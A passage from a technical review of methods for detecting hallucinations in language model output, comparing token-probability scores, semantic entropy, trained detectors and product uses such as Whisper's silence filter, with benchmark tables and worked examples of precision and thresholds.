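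All of these models are now several generations old, and CCP's lead has not held in every later test. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) compared methods on 12 datasets that included summaries, translations and exam questions. CCP averaged 0.332, below sequence probability (0.357) and perplexity (0.385), and it beat sequence probability on only three datasets. Many of these tasks call for a short answer to a specific question, so there is little uncertainty about which fact to mention, which is the uncertainty CCP is meant to remove. Some of CCP's creators have since moved on to small trained modules that use a model's internal signals. According to *Truth from uncertainty*, an article from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where several of them work, these modules achieved state-of-the-art results in detecting false claims.

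### HalluEntity

CCP scores a whole claim, but a reader may want to know which words in it are wrong. *HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset for testing whether uncertainty scores can locate those words. The team started with 157 ChatGPT biographies that other researchers had split into short facts and checked against Wikipedia. GPT-4o then divided each biography into "entities" and used the checked facts to label each one as true or hallucinated. If a biography correctly called Lanny Flaherty an American but gave the wrong birth date, "American" was labeled true and the date was labeled a hallucination. The team reviewed the labels by hand and searched Google to settle disagreements between GPT-4o and the original fact-check.

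The dataset has 18,785 entities, of which 15% are hallucinated. These "entities" include words like "is" and "in" and even commas, all normally marked true. A detector can therefore do better than chance just by telling names from prepositions.

Yeh and colleagues tested five scores with 17 open models from eight families, ranging from 2.7 billion parameters to a version of Mixtral with 8 × 22 billion. Each model assigned probabilities to the tokens of the biographies, which ChatGPT had written. Fadeeva and colleagues had criticised this arrangement in earlier work, because the model that supplies the probabilities might have written something quite different. The results therefore show how well one model's probabilities reveal another model's errors. A model's probabilities may be better or worse at revealing its own errors.

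An earlier version of the paper, *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (2025), gives detailed results. The table shows those for Llama 3 8B, with precision and recall at the threshold that gives the best F1 score, their harmonic mean.

| Score | AUROC | Area under precision-recall curve | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative logprob | 0.57 | 0.17 | 18% | 74% |
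| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.18 | 17% | 86% |
| CCP | 0.57 | 0.25 | 15% | 100% |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.27 | 26% | 51% |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.40 | 38% | 66% |

The choice of score mattered much more than the choice of model. Across all 17 models, the AUROC of the negative logprob ranged from 0.54 to 0.62, and that of Focus ranged from 0.74 to 0.79. Llama 3 70B did no better than the 8B version.

CCP had a recall of 100%, but its precision was 15%, the same as the share of hallucinations in the data, so the best threshold flagged everything. This happened with 16 of the 17 models. The implementation may be part of the reason. Yeh and colleagues gave the NLI model the preceding context, and Fadeeva and colleagues had found that too much context made the model classify too many alternatives as having the same meaning. If this gives most entities the same perfect score, no threshold can separate them.

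### Why plain token probabilities flag too much

The negative logprob had almost the same problem. Out of 1,000 entities, 150 would be hallucinated. At its best threshold, the score would flag about 620 and catch 111 of those 150. Flagging 620 at random would catch 93.

One cause is uncertainty about what to mention next. Yeh and colleagues cite a biography that lists three of the actress Taral Hicks's films. The films could come in any order, so several titles share the probability after "appearing in films such as", and the first title, *A Bronx Tale*, looks suspicious even though it is correct. This especially affects names, because a biography often has many true names to choose from.

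Sentence position also makes single-token scores less reliable. In the first six words of a sentence, 9% were hallucinated, compared with 36% in the last six. But the models were least certain at the start, where many continuations are possible, and grew more certain as the earlier words narrowed the options. A single probability threshold therefore produced false alarms early in the sentence and missed errors late in it.

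*False Positives in Entity-Level Hallucination Detection*, a blog post about the same experiments, suggests further explanations but doesn't test them. Correct technical terms may look improbable because they are rare in training text, and averaging token scores over an entity may discard useful context.

### Weighting words by relevance

SAR and Focus both start from ordinary token probabilities but give some tokens more weight than others. *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (Duan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), which introduced SAR, observes that words with little meaning often account for most of a sentence's uncertainty. For example, when a model answers a question about mass and volume with "density of an object", the most uncertain token can be "of".

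To measure a token's relevance, SAR deletes it and has a separate model judge how similar the text still is to the original. If $g$ is that similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, the relevance of token $z_i$ in answer $s$ to question $x$ is:

$$R(z_i) = 1 - |g(x \cup s,\ x \cup s \setminus \{z_i\})|$$

SAR divides each relevance by the total for the answer, so that the weights $\tilde{R}$ add up to one, and multiplies each token's negative logprob by its weight:

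$$\text{score}(z_i) = -\log p(z_i \mid s_{<i}, x)\,\tilde{R}(z_i)$$

Suppose the negative logprobs of "density", "of", "an" and "object" are 0.3, 2.0, 0.2 and 0.1. The token "of" then accounts for 77% of the total. Weighting the four tokens by 0.80, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.10 lowers its share to 28% and raises the share of "density" to 67%.

In Duan and colleagues' own tests, this weighting barely helped. Across four chat models and two sets of questions, its average AUROC was 0.678, compared with 0.675 for unweighted sequence probability. A second part of their method, which compares whole answers, reached 0.727. That part can't locate an error within a sentence, so HalluEntity uses only the token weights. The weights helped more there, probably because the dataset contains so many function words.

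The weights also make SAR miss some errors. In one HalluEntity biography, SAR gave "Santa Cruz" a low score because deleting either "Santa" or "Cruz" alone hardly changed the meaning of the sentence. This helps explain why SAR missed about half of the hallucinations.

### Passing suspicion forward

Focus, from Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection with Stronger Focus*, changes more of the calculation. In the form that Yeh and colleagues tested, the score of token $i$ is:

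$$y_i = \mathbb{1}[x_i \in K]\,(h_i + 0.9\,p_i)$$

The first factor is 1 if the token belongs to a keyword and 0 otherwise, so words like "is" and "to" can never look suspicious. The term $h_i$ is the token's own uncertainty:

$$h_i = -\log \hat{p}(x_i) + 2^{H_i}$$

$H_i$ is the entropy in bits, and $2^{H_i}$ can be read as the number of options the model is choosing between. It is 1 when the model is certain and 4 when four tokens are equally likely. Before computing either part, Focus adjusts the probabilities by how rare each token is in a large collection of documents:

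$$\hat{p}(v) = \frac{p(v)\,\text{idf}(v)}{\sum_{u} p(u)\,\text{idf}(u)}$$

Inverse document frequency (idf) is high for tokens that appear in few documents, so weighting by it reduces the influence of common words that could also have come next.

The term $p_i$ carries suspicion forward from earlier tokens:

$$p_i = \sum_{j<i} a_{ij}\,y_j$$

The weights $a_{ij}$ add up to one and come from the model's attention, which determines how much each earlier token influences the current one. If half of a token's attention falls on a keyword with a score of 4 and the rest on tokens with a score of 0, then $p_i$ is 2 and the token's score rises by 1.8. Focus can therefore flag a word that the model wrote confidently but that depends on a doubtful one. This made Focus miss fewer errors late in a sentence but raise more false alarms there, because a true statement can follow a doubtful one.

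The keyword filter alone probably explains some, but not all, of Focus's advantage over plain probabilities. In HalluEntity, 31% of proper nouns, 34% of other nouns and 36% of numbers were hallucinated. The paper's word counts imply that a rule flagging all of these words, without using probabilities, would have a precision of about 33% and an AUROC of a little over 0.6. This is a rough comparison, because the counts are by word and the results in the table are by entity.

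Focus still raised many false alarms on names, and it marked *A Bronx Tale* as suspicious. Every method also performed poorly when errors were rare. In the 54 biographies where fewer than 10% of the entities were hallucinated, the best F1 scores were only around 0.2. A detector for a more accurate model would encounter such low error rates most of the time.

### Concepts without token probabilities

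Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *CLUE*, avoid token probabilities altogether. Their program samples five answers to the same question from GPT-3.5 and has the model list the concepts in each one. In CLUE, a concept is a short summary of an idea, such as "Apple's establishment in 1976", and need not use the answer's own words. The program merges near-duplicates into one list. An NLI model then estimates the probability $s_{ij}$ that answer $i$ implies concept $j$, and the concept's uncertainty is the average negative logarithm over the $N$ answers:

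$$U(c_j) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log s_{ij}$$

These probabilities measure how well an answer supports a concept, so CLUE works with models that return only text. But its scores again include uncertainty about what to mention. In an example about the founding of Apple, the names of the three founders had an uncertainty of 0.004 because every answer gave them. The true fact that Ronald Wayne sold his stake had an uncertainty of 7.965 because only one answer mentioned it.

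On three sets of questions, Wang and colleagues report average AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.88. They counted a concept as hallucinated if the NLI model found little support for it in a reference answer. A true detail missing from the reference could therefore count as a hallucination, so these figures measure agreement with the reference more than truth. They can't be compared directly with the results for CCP or Focus.

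## First-token confidence and detectors trained on probabilities

CLUE samples five answers to each question, so it takes about five times as much compute as a detector that uses the token probabilities of a single answer. Semantic entropy, which *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced, is the best-known method based on repeated sampling, and developers of detectors that need less compute usually compare their results with it.

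### Semantic entropy

The program first samples several answers to the same question. It then uses an NLI model to group them by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. Finally, it computes the entropy over the groups:

$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{k} \hat{p}(C_k)\log \hat{p}(C_k)$$

Here $\hat{p}(C_k)$ is the estimated probability of group $C_k$. The original method adds up the sequence probabilities of the answers in each group. A simpler version uses the share of samples that fall into the group, so it needs only text.

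Suppose a model answers the Nabokov question ten times, with "Saint Petersburg" four times, "St Petersburg" three times, "Moscow" twice and "Paris" once. Treating each wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of 1.28. Counting the two spellings as one answer gives groups of seven, two and one, and the entropy falls to 0.80. If all ten answers named Saint Petersburg, in either spelling, the entropy of the grouped answers would be zero.

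Semantic entropy would also be zero if all ten answers named Moscow. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore aim the method only at hallucinations they call confabulations. These are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so the model is likely to give a different one when asked again. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, semantic entropy consistently detected errors better than token-level confidence did, both on short questions and in longer texts. The method requires generating extra answers, often ten per question, and comparing them with NLI.

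### The first token of an answer

Gabriel and Wang (2026) argue in *The First Token Knows* that sampling uses extra compute to estimate something the model has already computed. In the Nabokov example, about 64% of sampled answers would begin with "Saint" and 24% with "St", because those are the probabilities of the two tokens. In a short factual answer, the first token often determines which answer follows, so the first-token probabilities should show most of the disagreement among sampled answers.

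Their score, first-token confidence, uses the first token that belongs to the answer itself, after any spaces, punctuation or label such as "Answer:". The program takes the 100 most probable tokens at that position, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and compares their entropy $H$ with the highest possible value:

$$\phi_{\text{first}} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log 100}$$

The Nabokov example has an entropy of 0.95. Since log 100 is 4.61, its score is 1 − 0.95 / 4.61, or 0.79. The table compares it with other invented distributions.

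| Probabilities of the first tokens | Entropy | First-token confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One token at 0.97, three at 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.96 |
| 0.64, 0.24, 0.09, 0.03 (Nabokov) | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Ten tokens at 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.50 |
| 100 tokens at 0.01 | 4.61 | 0 |

The score of 0.79 understates the model's confidence in the city, because the formula treats "Saint" and "St" as competing answers. Adding their probabilities together first would raise the score to 0.91.

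Gabriel and Wang tested the score on 1,000 questions from each of PopQA and TriviaQA, two collections of short factual questions. Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B answered from memory, and a larger Qwen model graded the answers. Each model then answered every question ten more times. The main score they compared it with, semantic agreement, was the share of those ten answers that meant the same as the original. The table shows the mean AUROC over the three models.

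| Score | Answers needed | PopQA | TriviaQA | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 1 | 0.875 | 0.764 | 0.820 |
| Semantic agreement | 11 | 0.839 | 0.748 | 0.793 |
| Agreement in exact wording | 11 | 0.834 | 0.748 | 0.791 |
| Agreement on the first word | 11 | 0.802 | 0.703 | 0.752 |
| Confidence the model states when asked | 1 | 0.705 | 0.695 | 0.700 |

First-token confidence scored highest in five of the six combinations of model and question set, and was 0.002 behind in the sixth. Its lead over semantic agreement was statistically significant in just three, so Gabriel and Wang claim only that it matches that method. Combining the two scores raised AUROC by only 0.021 on average, which suggests that the ten extra sampled answers added little information.

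The comparison somewhat favors the score that takes less compute. Semantic agreement over ten samples can take only eleven values, which usually lowers AUROC. Agreement also discards information that semantic entropy keeps. If the original answer was "Saint Petersburg" and five of the ten samples match it, agreement is 0.5 whatever the other five are. Semantic entropy is 0.69 if the other five are all "Moscow" and 1.50 if they are five different cities. Gabriel and Wang didn't test semantic entropy. They also didn't test sequence probability or the plain probability of the first token, so it is unclear whether computing an entropy improves on those simpler scores.

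The researchers don't expect the score to catch confident falsehoods, where nearly all the probability is on a wrong first token. They also make no claim about long answers, which contain many facts that aren't yet determined when the model generates the first token. The score's lead over semantic agreement already shrank from 0.036 on PopQA to 0.016 on TriviaQA, where answers were longer and more varied.

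### The first token of an error

In a longer text, the closest equivalent is the first token of each false passage. Snel and Oh studied these tokens in RAGTruth, a collection of chatbot responses in which annotators marked the hallucinated spans. They recomputed the probabilities for responses from Mistral 7B and the 7B, 13B and 70B Llama 2 chat models. In all four models, entropy separated the first token of a hallucinated span from non-hallucinated tokens with an AUROC close to 0.8. For later tokens in the span, the AUROC was slightly above 0.5.

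This supports using the minimum as a concept score. The median span was six to eight tokens long, so an average would depend mostly on the later tokens, whose probabilities were barely better than guessing.

Part of the 0.8 may reflect the difference between the start and the middle of a phrase. Snel and Oh compared the first hallucinated tokens with all non-hallucinated tokens, many of which simply continue a word or name. They checked that tokens in ordinary text don't follow the same pattern by position in the response. But they didn't compare the first tokens of false names with those of true names, which is the comparison a concept detector has to make. The AUROC for first tokens also varied widely from one response to another.

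### Training a detector

The minimum, perplexity and first-token confidence are fixed formulas. A developer with enough answers marked right or wrong can instead train a small network to find whatever pattern in the probabilities separates the right answers from the wrong ones.

*Beyond Next Token Probabilities* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2026) introduces LOS-Net, a network with about a million parameters. At each position, LOS-Net takes the 1,000 highest probabilities in descending order, along with the probability and rank of the token the language model wrote. A token with a probability of 0.5 may have one rival at 0.5 or fifty at 0.01 each, and its probability alone can't distinguish these cases. Bar-Shalom and colleagues prove that LOS-Net can approximate the minimum, the average and similar formulas as closely as desired. They trained it on right and wrong answers from three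 tasks: answering HotpotQA questions without supporting text, answering questions about film roles, and classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

*HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) uses only the top 20 logprobs at each position, which it treats as a time series. It adds five features computed from these logprobs, including the entropy of the tokens that the model didn't write. A recurrent network with 5 million parameters processes the answer in both directions and bases its result on the 15% of positions where its internal signal is strongest.

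HALT's training labels came from existing datasets and covered about 60,000 responses in chat, question answering, summarisation and data description. The "hallucinations" in the test data also included reasoning mistakes, such as counting a carrot as a fruit. The probabilities came from Llama 3.1 8B. As in HalluEntity, the model that supplied them had not necessarily written the text.

LOS-Net and HALT both ignore which token each probability belongs to. If a model divides its probability between "big" and "small", the values can be the same as when it divides it between "big" and "huge", although only "small" would change the meaning. Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues (2026) add the tokens back in *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities*. Their detector, GURI, takes the ten most probable tokens at each position and pairs each probability with a code for the token's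 text. The code is a fixed list of 3,072 random numbers, and the same text gets the same code whichever model produced it. The rest of the network follows LOS-Net. For each model and question set, they trained GURI on about 8,000 answers. A program marked an answer as right if it contained the reference answer.

### What training adds

The table gives AUROCs from Bar-Shalom and colleagues' tests. In each cell, the first number is for Mistral 7B and the second for Llama 3 8B.

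| Detector | HotpotQA | Film roles | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum token probability | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.60 / 0.65 | 0.51 / 0.57 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.68 / 0.66 | 0.70 / 0.72 | 0.62 / 0.75 |
| Network trained on written tokens only | 0.70 / 0.67 | 0.68 / 0.76 | 0.90 / 0.85 |
| LOS-Net | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.72 / 0.77 | 0.95 / 0.91 |

LOS-Net beat semantic entropy in all six cases while using a single answer. On film reviews, most of its advantage over the minimum came from training, because a network given only the written tokens' probabilities and ranks reached 0.90 for Mistral. Film reviews have only two possible verdicts, so a network might learn, for example, that the model errs more often in one direction. This would help on film reviews but reveal little about hallucination in general.

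The long tail of the distribution contributed little to detection. On HotpotQA, cutting the input from 1,000 probabilities to the top ten, which held more than 99% of the probability, lowered the AUROC for Mistral from 0.729 to 0.718.

Shapiro and colleagues measured HALT mainly by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and faithful responses. HALT scored 0.67 across all tasks, compared with 0.64 for Lettuce, a text classifier about 30 times its size, and 0.34 for perplexity. They set one threshold per detector for all tasks, so macro-F1 understates how well simple scores such as perplexity rank responses. On RAGTruth, HALT led perplexity by 0.66 to 0.26 on macro-F1 but only by 0.71 to 0.63 on AUROC, evidently because perplexity's threshold was wrong for that dataset.

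Tests of HALT show that the sequence of values carries information. Standard classifiers given only summary statistics of each response reached a macro-F1 of at most 0.43. Response length didn't explain HALT's results, since length predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of only 0.56, compared with 0.72 for HALT. On code, however, HALT's macro-F1 was 0.48, while the entropy of the unwritten tokens reached 0.67 with no training beyond setting a threshold.

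Goldshtein and colleagues tested GURI on Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 3 8B, using three question sets for each model. GURI's mean AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.72 for LOS-Net and about 0.60 for the best simple summary of the written tokens' probabilities. On OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GURI's mean was 0.72 and LOS-Net's was 0.67, although GURI did slightly worse on TriviaQA.

GURI's gain may come mainly from its network learning, over thousands of examples, that certain tokens tend to appear among the alternatives when an answer is wrong, rather than from telling "small" from "huge". Its random codes contain no information about which words are synonyms. When the team replaced them with codes from a language model, which do contain that information, AUROC fell in all nine cases, though the two sets of codes also differed in scale.

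### Moving to another model or task

A trained detector is most useful if it still works when the developer switches language models. Without further training, LOS-Net didn't beat the simple probability scores on a new model or task. After further training on labelled examples from the new model or task, it beat the best of those scores in 15 of 18 switches between models and 15 of 18 between tasks.

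HALT also transferred poorly between models. When Shapiro and colleagues applied the detector trained on Llama's probabilities to those of Qwen 2.5 7B, its macro-F1 fell from 0.67 to 0.54, close to the 0.51 expected from random guessing in proportion to the two classes. They attribute the drop to differences in how models spread their probability, such as the usual range of their entropies. Training a new HALT detector takes only minutes on one graphics processor and can reuse the same labelled responses, because the new model only has to assign probabilities to existing text. Detectors trained separately for eight models, from 360 million to 70 billion parameters, scored between 0.59 and 0.67.

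HALT did better on new tasks. Its training data left out five kinds of reasoning task and a set of world-knowledge questions, and it scored between 0.57 and 0.77 on all of these except code. The team used some examples of these tasks to choose settings and the threshold, so the tasks were not completely new. In a separate test, Llama wrote its own answers to questions from datasets outside the training data. HALT's AUROC was 0.90 on SQuAD, where the answer is in a supplied passage, but 0.65 on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, and 0.59 on XSUM, a set of news summaries. Semantic entropy did better than HALT on CoQA, at 0.78, but worse on SQuAD, at 0.55, and XSUM, at 0.47.

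GURI transferred better between models than between question sets. Without any training on the new model, it beat the transferred LOS-Net in 17 of 18 switches, by 0.11 to 0.14 on average depending on the question set. It also beat the new model's own best simple score in 17 of 18 switches, while LOS-Net did so in only seven. GURI kept a small lead over LOS-Net when transferred between HotpotQA and TriviaQA, both of which the models answered from memory. When one question set supplied a passage and the other didn't, GURI's mean AUROC was 0.53, close to guessing.

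### What labelled examples cost

A fixed formula can rank answers from a new model or on a new subject immediately. A trained detector first needs someone to collect and label answers, and it learns any errors in the labels. GURI's labels illustrate the problem. In the tests on open models, Goldshtein and colleagues let each response run to 100 tokens, even if the model had already signalled that it was finished. If the reference answer appeared anywhere in the surplus text, the program labelled the response correct. It also labelled a refusal as a hallucination unless the refusal contained the reference answer.

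Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, use labels only to set a scale. They collect the token entropies from a model's correct answers and let $F_0(h)$ be the share of those entropies that are no higher than $h$. Their calibrated entropy score (CES) combines an answer's mean entropy $\bar{h}$ and its highest entropy $h_{\max}$:

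$$\text{CES} = \sqrt{F_0(\bar{h}) \cdot F_0(h_{\max})}$$

If the mean is at least as high as 80% of the reference entropies and the maximum is at least as high as 99% of them, the score is 0.89. A second version builds the scale from all the model's answers, right or wrong, so it needs no labels. It did at least as well as the first, and across ten models and eight question sets its performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of semantic entropy and several other methods that use many samples.

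The label-free version, though, improved only slightly on ordinary formulas. In the detailed results for Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, its AUROC was at most 0.021 higher than that of perplexity, and it was lower on six of the 16 combinations of model and question set. Villani and colleagues add that CES works less well on answers of fewer than ten tokens, and that no test of this kind can find an error whose entropies look like those of a correct answer.

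### When every sample agrees

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, compared token probabilities and semantic entropy on seven datasets, using Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. For most tasks, they sampled ten responses to each prompt. The share of hallucinated cases in which all the samples were grouped as having the same meaning ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on summaries of financial texts. Semantic entropy was zero in these cases, so it couldn't distinguish them from correct answers that the model gave every time.

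Their way of grouping answers may have raised these figures. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its content, and grouped answers whose embeddings were similar enough. Two answers that differ only in a date or one digit of an amount can easily end up in the same group. In one of their examples, the model got the day and month right but wrote 2021 instead of 2022. An NLI model, which checks whether answers imply each other, might have separated more answers like these.

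Their token score, TopK, uses the same samples. It averages the entropy over the top few candidates for each token, then adds the variance of the samples' average logprobs. When all samples agreed, the median TopK score was higher for hallucinations than for correct answers on six of the seven datasets, all but SQuAD. But depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of these hallucinations scored below the median correct answer, compared with about 50% for an uninformative score.

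The table shows the AUROCs for GPT-4.1-mini. The last column is the best of three versions of a classifier that Pawar and colleagues trained on both token probabilities and differences in meaning.

| Dataset | Semantic entropy | TopK | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Financial summaries | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
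| HotpotQA | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| SQuAD | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Questions about long documents | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

TopK did best on finance and law questions, where many errors were in exact names, dates and amounts. In a separate test on these questions, using three candidates per token instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.62 to 0.72. The datasets had only 30 to 200 examples each, and on every one the best method's confidence interval overlapped with at least one competitor's.

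Across models and datasets, the trained classifier was best or tied for best in 11 of 26 comparisons and within 0.05 of the best in 20. On SQuAD, where it had a large lead, the strongest signal in nearly every run was the length of the response, because correct answers are short phrases copied from a passage. The lead therefore had little to do with uncertainty.

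## Why probability checks spread to products, and how they did there

A formula such as the minimum token probability doesn't require several extra answers to every question, as semantic entropy does, or labelled examples, as a trained detector does. The model has to compute the probabilities anyway, so a program can score an answer as soon as it arrives, without a second request, a search or a reference text. The same formula works on any model that reports probabilities, although the threshold may have to change.

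### The uqlm toolkit

*Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) introduced uqlm, a public Python toolkit from the US healthcare company CVS Health. Each of its detectors gives an answer a confidence score from 0 to 1. Two use token probabilities, taking either the minimum or the normalised product over the whole answer. Six others, including a version of semantic entropy, compare the answer with further sampled answers. In a "judge" scorer, a language model labels the answer correct, incorrect or uncertain. An ensemble takes a weighted average of the scores, with weights tuned on already graded answers.

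The two researchers tested these scorers on 1,000 questions from each of six public sets, with 15 extra samples per question. They could test the probability scores only on Gemini 1.0 Pro, because their access to GPT-3.5 didn't include probabilities. The table shows the F1 score of the best scorer of each type.

| Question set | Token probabilities | Extra samples | Judge | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
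| CSQA (multiple choice) | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| AI2-ARC (multiple choice) | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| NQ-Open (short facts) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| PopQA (short facts) | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| SVAMP (mathematics) | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

The best probability score beat the best judge on all six sets and came within 0.07 of the best sampling method, which needed 15 extra answers. The comparison slightly favours sampling because its best method was chosen from six scorers and the best probability score from only two. The minimum was the better probability score on four sets, and the normalised product was better on the two mathematics sets. The normalised product was later found to be better for GPT-4o-mini on mathematics problems too.

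These F1 scores look better than they are because they measure how well a scorer picks out correct answers, not hallucinations. Gemini got about 70% of the SVAMP questions right, so accepting every answer would have scored 0.82, not far below 0.86. It got 28% right on NQ-Open, so accepting every answer there would have scored 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the minimum.

### Advice from providers

Companies that sell access to models recommend similar checks. Together AI, which hosts open models, describes a program in its guide *Log probabilities* that uses a cheap model to sort emails into "work", "personal", "spam" or "other". If the first token of the label has a probability below 0.85, the program can send the email to a larger model. According to the guide, this probability is typically about 0.99 for a clear case and often between 0.5 and 0.7 for an ambiguous one.

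Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) suggests that critical applications accept a label only if its probability is above a threshold such as 90%, and that a person review the case if the top two labels have similar logprobs. Dong also recommends using the average logprob to measure how well retrieved documents support an answer. In a demonstration with a fictional knowledge base, good retrieval scores higher than poor or no retrieval. This test is too small to show that the score would catch unsupported answers in practice.

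Sorting emails is an easy case for token probabilities, because there are only a few possible answers. Together AI advises against using logprobs to judge whether open-ended text is correct, and warns that a score of 0.7 from one model isn't equivalent to 0.7 from another. Neither company gives error rates for its suggested threshold, so a developer would have to measure them.

### Medical exam questions

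In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 2,522 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. Each model had to reply with a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. The team compared each model's stated confidence with the probability it assigned to the letter's token.

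For each model, they chose the threshold that gave the largest difference between the share of wrong answers flagged and the share of right answers flagged. The table shows the results for six of the models, with token probability in the last three columns.

| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability | Threshold | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
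| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 100% | 87% | 21% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 100% | 83% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 99% | 90% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.73 | 91% | 71% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 98% | 63% | 34% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 92% | 88% | 56% |

Token probability ranked answers better than stated confidence did for all nine models. The models nearly always stated a confidence above 80, usually in multiples of five, so right and wrong answers often had the same score. Token probabilities were also too high, but they varied more.

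The raw percentages are misleading. For GPT-4o, the best threshold rounded to 100%, so an answer with a probability of 95%, which a user might reasonably trust, would fall below it. The team apparently chose the thresholds on the same questions they used to measure performance, so results on new questions would probably be slightly worse.

Token probability generally worked better for more accurate models. On an exam from mainland China, its AUROC was only 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for the small Llama. Even for GPT-4o, which got about 11% of the US exam questions wrong, 13% of the wrong answers (roughly 36) were above the threshold and would have passed the check.

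Bentegeac and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to free text. Perplexity over the whole reply did worse than the letter's probability for every model, probably because most of the reply was a fixed template unrelated to medicine. For Llama 3.1 70B, the AUROC was 0.77 with perplexity and 0.84 with the letter's probability.

### How many flags are right

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 10% are false, and a detector works as well as token probability did for GPT-4o. It flags 87% of the false answers and 21% of the right ones:

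- Of the 100 false answers, it flags 87 and misses 13.
- Of the 900 right answers, it flags 189 and passes 711.
- It therefore flags 276 answers, of which 87, or 32%, are false.

More than two thirds of the flags are false alarms, because there are nine times as many right answers as false ones. If $\pi$ is the share of answers that are false, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

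With the same recall and false-alarm rate, precision changes greatly with the share of false answers.

| False answers per 1,000 | Flags | Flags that are right | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 408 | 261 | 64% |
| 100 | 276 | 87 | 32% |
| 20 | 223 | 17 | 8% |

A developer can get fewer false alarms by lowering the threshold. If a lower threshold caught 50% of the false answers and flagged 4% of the right ones, the detector would raise 86 flags in the 10% case, 58% of them on false answers. But it would miss 50 false answers instead of 13.

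The better choice depends on what the program does with flagged answers. Sending 276 answers to a stronger model costs much less than sending all 1,000, and those 276 include most of the errors. Checking 276 answers at random would find only about 28 errors. If the program shows a warning to the user instead, two out of three warnings will be on correct answers, and people may start to ignore them.

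### Whisper's silence filter

OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper writes transcripts one token at a time, so it can use token probabilities to check them. It processes long recordings in windows of up to 30 seconds. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), the paper that introduced Whisper, describes two rules that compare the average logprob of a window's transcript with a threshold of −1, which corresponds to a normalised product of 0.37.

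1. **Retry.** If the average logprob is below −1, or if the text is very repetitive, Whisper transcribes the window again with more randomness. It can do this up to five times.
2. **Silence.** If the average logprob is below −1 and the model gives a special "no speech" token a probability above 0.6, the software treats the window as silent and drops the text.

The paper added its techniques one at a time and measured the word error rate on seven collections of long recordings. The retry rule didn't change the rate for any collection, so the average stayed at 10.6%. The silence rule lowered the average to 10.2%.

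Both rules are still in products. OpenAI's API reference page *Create transcription* says that by default the model uses log probability to determine when to raise the randomness. Cloudflare's *whisper large v3 turbo* documentation lists the same thresholds, −1 and 0.6, as defaults. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that Whisper's errors can also spread to other systems, because developers have trained newer recognisers such as Distil-Whisper on its transcripts.

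In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) found that about 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. They judged 38% of these inventions harmful. Invented text is much more common when the audio contains no speech. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) found it in 40% of 301,317 runs on such audio.

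The silence rule should catch these cases, but it drops text only if both conditions hold, so a transcript with a high average logprob always passes. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, applied the rule to 26,963 clips from collections of noise and everyday sounds. The rule passed 87% of the clips as speech with the large version of Whisper and 73% with the small version. The team didn't read the transcripts to check whether each one contained invented text.

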